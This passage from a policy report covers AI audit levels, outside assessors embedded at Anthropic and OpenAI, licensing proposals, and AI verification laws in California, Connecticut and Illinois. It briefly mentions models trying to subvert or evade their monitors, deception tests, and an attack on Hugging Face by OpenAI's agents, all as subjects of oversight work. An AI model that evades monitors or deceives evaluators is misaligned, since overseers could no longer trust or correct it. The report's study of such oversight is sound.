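At the first level, auditors might report that they found no sign of a dangerous ability in three weeks of testing. At the second, they would repeat some of the company's tests to see whether it had cherry-picked the results. They would also check that the model they examined is the one the company's customers are using. At the third, certificates would degrade automatically when something important changed. The fourth borrows from arms control and might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI. The fourth level also includes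 formal proof, applied to the software that keeps the records rather than to the model.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, very roughly, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level and $1 million or more at the second, and that the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. For a model that changes every month, twelve first-level audits would cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million a year. Permanent oversight might therefore cost no more than auditing each new version from scratch, and the auditors would learn far more.

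The paper proposes accrediting auditors from the second level up, through a programme with tiers and specialities. It also proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation. From the third level, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditors. The Gujarat experiment is a good reason to introduce that rule sooner, since auditors there reported false readings for the factories that chose and paid them.

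Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations would be obvious candidates for this work, so they have an interest in demand for audits, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Since January, two developers have let assessors in. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access.

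Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

Redactions can still remove most of the evidence a reader needs to check a conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, covers how far AI is speeding up the company's research. For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the terms it announced in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold details that could help rival developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe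 what was missing. But it said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September 2026. The programme that followed in November, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes, is narrower. It has four assessors:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
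- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

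The assessors can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had already said in September that it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. A short delay is sensible when a report describes a weakness that criminals could exploit, but harder to defend when customers are relying on the faulty system in the meantime.

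Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish results about it. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the managers, will get the unredacted findings, including those the public can't see.

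Apollo faces a different restriction, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that the team skipped a test, Apollo would need to find the gap in the records or get OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

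In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that this access falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's and plans a more complete assessment in early 2027.

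### Why these reports are not certificates

A certifier needs a stated standard that a product or company can fail. METR can report how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but no agreed standard sets a limit on that speedup. Apollo may find that a model tried to evade its monitors twice in a million tasks, but nobody has decided whether that is too often. The assessors do have a standard, AEF-1, but it covers their own working conditions and contains no pass mark for the models. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* explains that AEF-1 requires evaluators, for example, to publish rules on how they disclose the vulnerabilities they find.

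The reports also cover too little to certify a product. METR's first assessment at OpenAI concerns a single training run, which may end up in several products or none. There is no certificate to lapse if OpenAI changes the model the following week, and the assessors cannot stop a release. A hospital that bought a chatbot because "METR has assessed OpenAI" would be making the same mistake as one that treated an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof of accurate diagnoses.

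An accredited auditor could still use this kind of access to issue a certificate. The certificate would have to make a checkable claim, for example that the company ran all the tests its safety policy requires on a named version and released that version only after it passed. It would lapse with the next version. For now, readers can learn something from what the assessors were not allowed to see. Transluce has promised to publish which access requests OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected Transluce's conclusions.

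## Should the most capable AI models need a licence or a certificate?

Developers should probably need permission to release a model that could do more damage than they could pay for, but regulators don't yet have an agreed test for deciding when to grant it. The American states that acted in 2026 mostly chose something weaker. California will designate organisations to assess AI, but developers don't have to use them, and a good result doesn't give them immunity from lawsuits.

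### The case for permission before release

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. Under his proposal, the agency could revoke the licence of any company that broke its safety standards. Altman added that new rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source developers.

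Two senators on that subcommittee, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework that September. The framework, which never became law, would have had an independent body license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licensees would have had to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents.

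The main argument for a licence is that lawsuits can't deter a company from risking more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion is about to release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that to prevent the disaster.

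In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several drove into a construction closure, although no injuries had been reported. A dangerous AI model may give regulators no such warning, because its first visible failure may be a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon it helped someone make.

Interest in the idea has revived. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wants regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with outside testing of large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that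 failed.

Altman has moved in the other direction, telling another Senate committee in 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. OpenAI now says it would prefer federal law to require independent technical assessments, CIO Dive reported, but such a law would not necessarily require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

### Objections to licensing

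Aircraft regulators know what to test because engineers have investigated a century of crashes. AI has no such record, and Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it was "not obvious" which standards would be appropriate. A regulator could start with a few dangers it can describe, such as by refusing a licence to any model that gives untrained people effective help with a biological weapon. It would still have to decide how much help should disqualify a model.

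Business groups have also used the lack of standards to argue against creating institutions that might develop them. When California considered a register of AI auditors, the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations opposed it, partly on the grounds that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent". They were right that auditors were scarce, but standards are unlikely to develop if every law has to wait for them.

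Licences could also protect the companies that already have them from competition. If a licence costs $5 million to obtain, that is 0.05 percent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion, and half the revenue of a rival that takes in $10 million. A threshold can exempt small companies, but a company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. Amodei would base the threshold on the computing power that goes into a model, but developers keep finding ways to achieve the same results with less. If they need only a third as much each year as the year before, in two years a rival could use a ninth of the computing power to match a model that is just over the threshold today.

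In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. He questioned whether regulation should be based on a model's cost and computing power or on its actual risks.

Governments also employ few people who can judge advanced AI. A draft of SB 813, a later Californian bill, proposed a seven-member commission to set standards. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other use of AI. An agency that checked models only for a few named dangers before licensing them would need a narrower range of experts. It could also hire outside testers, but the Boeing case suggests it would need enough expertise of its own to notice when they were wrong.

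Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run or alter it. They can't then withdraw the model or monitor how people use it, so a licence that required either would amount to a ban. Banning most open models would be a loss, because researchers study them and small companies build on them. But if a model could help someone start an epidemic, its developer's inability to withdraw it is a reason to check it before release.

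Finally, developers might move abroad. A licence to sell would still apply to them, just as foreign companies need American clearance to sell medical devices in the United States. It would have less effect on a company that trains a dangerous model overseas and uses it only internally, or that publishes the weights for anyone to download. Only an agreement between countries could cover those cases.

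### What California enacted

Fathom, an American non-profit, promotes an alternative to licensing based on independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government designates to assess AI systems. In Fathom's model, the government sets public safety goals, competing verifiers design tests for meeting them, and developers choose whether to take part. Developers whose systems pass receive a seal and some advantage in court.

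Fathom sponsored SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is more modest than Fathom's model. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating verifiers and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess AI risks, employ qualified staff and manage conflicts of interest. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods.

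A verifier must not rely on the company it assesses to run or manage itself. The company may pay the verifier at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. The act explicitly lets developers release models without any assessment.

The act sets no minimum level of safety for models and creates no certificate. Designated verifiers must report to the state every year on their methods and on changes in their funding or governance. The act doesn't require them to report how many models they assessed or how many did badly, so outsiders may find it hard to tell a strict verifier from a lenient one.

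AB 1405, signed the same day, covers people who audit AI for compliance with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 nobody may sell or carry out such an audit in California without registering. Registration is therefore a kind of licence for auditors, but an easy one to get. Applicants describe their services, methods and qualifications, and the act requires no exam.

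Registered auditors have firmer duties once they start work. They can't audit systems they helped build, or assign anyone who had a major role in the client's audited work within the past year. Their reports must list what they could not examine and include a signed statement that the audit followed the law. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. An earlier version of the law barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit.

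Registration may not matter much at first, because as of July 2026 no Californian law required an independent audit of an AI system. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told CIO Dive that she sees the two acts as a first step towards requiring more audits.

### From immunity to evidence

The original version of SB 813 had the state's Attorney General designate private certifiers, and gave developers a safe harbour from lawsuits over certified systems. Legislators weakened this protection considerably over the next 18 months.

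| Version | Effect of a certificate or audit if someone sues over harm |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A certificate is a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, until it sees evidence to the contrary |
| January 2026 | No special protection |
| July 2026 amendments, kept in the final act | An audit is relevant to the case but does not decide it |

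Suppose a hospital uses a certified AI system to calculate drug doses. Forty other hospitals report that the system sometimes confuses micrograms with milligrams, but the developer delays fixing the error. A patient then receives an overdose and suffers injuries that cost $2 million.

Under the first version, the certificate would defeat the patient's claim unless she proved intentional misconduct. Under the second, she could use the 40 reports to overcome the presumption. Under the final act, the developer can present its audit and the patient can present the reports for the court to weigh.

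These rules also affect whether the developer makes the repair. Suppose the repair costs $500,000 and would remove a 50 percent chance of such an injury. A developer that has to pay for injuries faces an expected loss of $1 million, so the repair is worthwhile. If the court would side with the developer because of an audit in three cases out of ten, the expected loss is $700,000, which is still more than the repair costs. With immunity, the expected loss is zero, so the developer no longer saves money by making the repair.

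The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the bill's first version, makes a similar argument about companies that use certified AI, because the bill would have protected them too. In its example, a company notices serious faults in a certified driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer. The analysis adds that such a company would be better off not looking for faults, since faults it didn't know about couldn't be used to prove intent.

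Supporters of a safe harbour can fairly reply that developers need some reason to undergo a voluntary check, and the final act offers them very little. A trial lawyers' association, the Consumer Attorneys of California, noted that courts could already consider whether a company had followed reasonable safety practices. The clause about audits may therefore change few cases. The technology association TechNet had complained that the January 2026 version lacked "clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

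### Connecticut, Illinois and Virginia

Other states have made different choices about who takes part and what a good result is worth.

| State | Who takes part | Who checks | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Volunteers | Verifiers that the state designates | Relevant evidence in lawsuits over harm |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 | Volunteers | Up to five verifiers that the state approves | Evidence in some private lawsuits, but not in cases brought by the state |
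| Illinois, SB 315 | All large frontier developers | A third party that the developer hires | State officials can read the report |
| Virginia, SB 384 and HB 797 | Nobody yet | A state commission is studying the idea | None |

Connecticut has gone furthest with Fathom's model. It enacted a pilot on 27 May 2026 in the law described in Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). HB 5222, now the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), replaces that pilot with a similar one that takes effect in October 2027 and ends in March 2031.

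A verified developer in Connecticut that is sued over an injury or property damage can show its verification to the court, but only if the verifier checked for that kind of harm. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) lists three exceptions: the developer acted recklessly or worse, misled the verifier, or failed to make a correction the verifier required. In the drug-dose example, the patient's lawyer would argue that ignoring 40 reports was reckless.

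These conditions seem well designed, because they reward developers for being honest with the verifier and fixing what it finds. Verifiers must also have procedures to reassess a model after a material change, such as new training data or a new use. But the state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it takes effect. That is probably too soon to tell whether verified models cause less harm, though the state may know by then whether developers are applying.

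Illinois's SB 315 makes outside audits compulsory. The legislature passed it in May 2026, and by July the governor had signalled that he would sign it. It applies to developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire a third party every year to check whether they have complied with the bill. The lead auditor signs the report, state officials can read it, and the developer publishes a summary.

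Developers covered by this bill must be audited, so they can't avoid a bad audit by not applying. But the audit largely checks whether the company has written an adequate plan and followed it, so a company with an unambitious plan could pass. The bill also tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist for AI.

A draft federal bill released in June 2026 would license the verifiers who audit AI developers, rather than the developers themselves. Large developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to report twice a year on their compliance and on whether their safety plans were adequate.

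### Competition between verifiers

If developers can choose their verifier, verifiers may compete by being lenient. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis warned of a "race to the bottom" for this reason. Suppose 20 developers each have a model with a serious weakness, and five verifiers would catch it 90, 80, 70, 60 and 30 percent of the time. About 7 developers would pass if they were spread evenly among the verifiers, compared with 14 if they all chose the most lenient one.

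Connecticut's pilot could allow lenient verification, because each verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk. The state can reject a weak definition, and it can revoke a verifier's approval if harm from a verified model exposes a serious deficiency in the verifier's methods. But revocation could take years if such harm is rare. A common set of tests that every verifier must run would make leniency easier to spot.

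California bans paying verifiers by results, but this removes only the crudest incentive to favour the developer. A verifier that charges a flat fee still wants to be hired again next year, as Gujarat's pollution auditors presumably did. Verifiers may also need expensive resources that only the developer can easily provide. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 worth of free access to its models, which METR used to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

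In 2025 Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organisations were qualified to become certifiers, and that it was one of them. Fathom says that it takes no donations from companies, but it was sponsoring a bill that could have brought it paying clients. If Fathom was right that so few organisations were qualified, there may be too few certifiers for them to compete much by lowering their standards, but the state would also find it hard to suspend one.

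### What gave the Underwriters Laboratories mark its force

Fathom compares its model to financial auditing and product safety certification. Financial audits owe much of their force to the law, which requires them for American companies listed on the stock market. The best-known American safety certifier is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on electrical goods. No federal law requires the mark on most household products, so UL looks like a success for voluntary certification.

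But manufacturers had strong reasons to want it. Fire insurers paid to set up the laboratory in 1894, when electric wiring was new and often caught fire. Because they paid for fire damage, they had good reason to want strict tests. Cities and states then adopted electrical codes that require approved equipment, and inspectors commonly accept a recognised laboratory's mark as proof. Many large retailers won't stock electrical goods without such a mark, and federal workplace rules require one for many kinds of equipment. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, as AI developers would, but a manufacturer that looks for a lenient laboratory still has to satisfy inspectors and retailers.

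Few companies or laws so far require AI models to be independently verified. App stores, cloud companies and large corporate customers could refuse unverified models, as retailers refuse toasters without a safety mark. The closest legal requirement is the EU's CE marking for high-risk AI systems, but in most cases developers assess their own systems. California's act doesn't require even state agencies to buy verified AI.

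Insurers have begun to react, but they are not yet demanding certificates. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Exclusions could eventually make verification more valuable, because an insurer could offer to restore cover to companies whose systems pass a test it trusts.

To trust a test, an insurer needs to see whether systems that pass it lead to fewer claims. If a fire insurer covers 100,000 buildings and one in 200 has a fire each year, it sees about 500 fires annually and can soon tell whether approved wiring reduces that number. An insurer could learn in the same way about chatbots that promise customers refunds they aren't entitled to, but not about biological weapons or loss of control, because it has no past claims to study. Nor could any insurer pay for $10 trillion of damage. Insurance is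 therefore unlikely to give certificates much force against the dangers that led to the licensing proposals.
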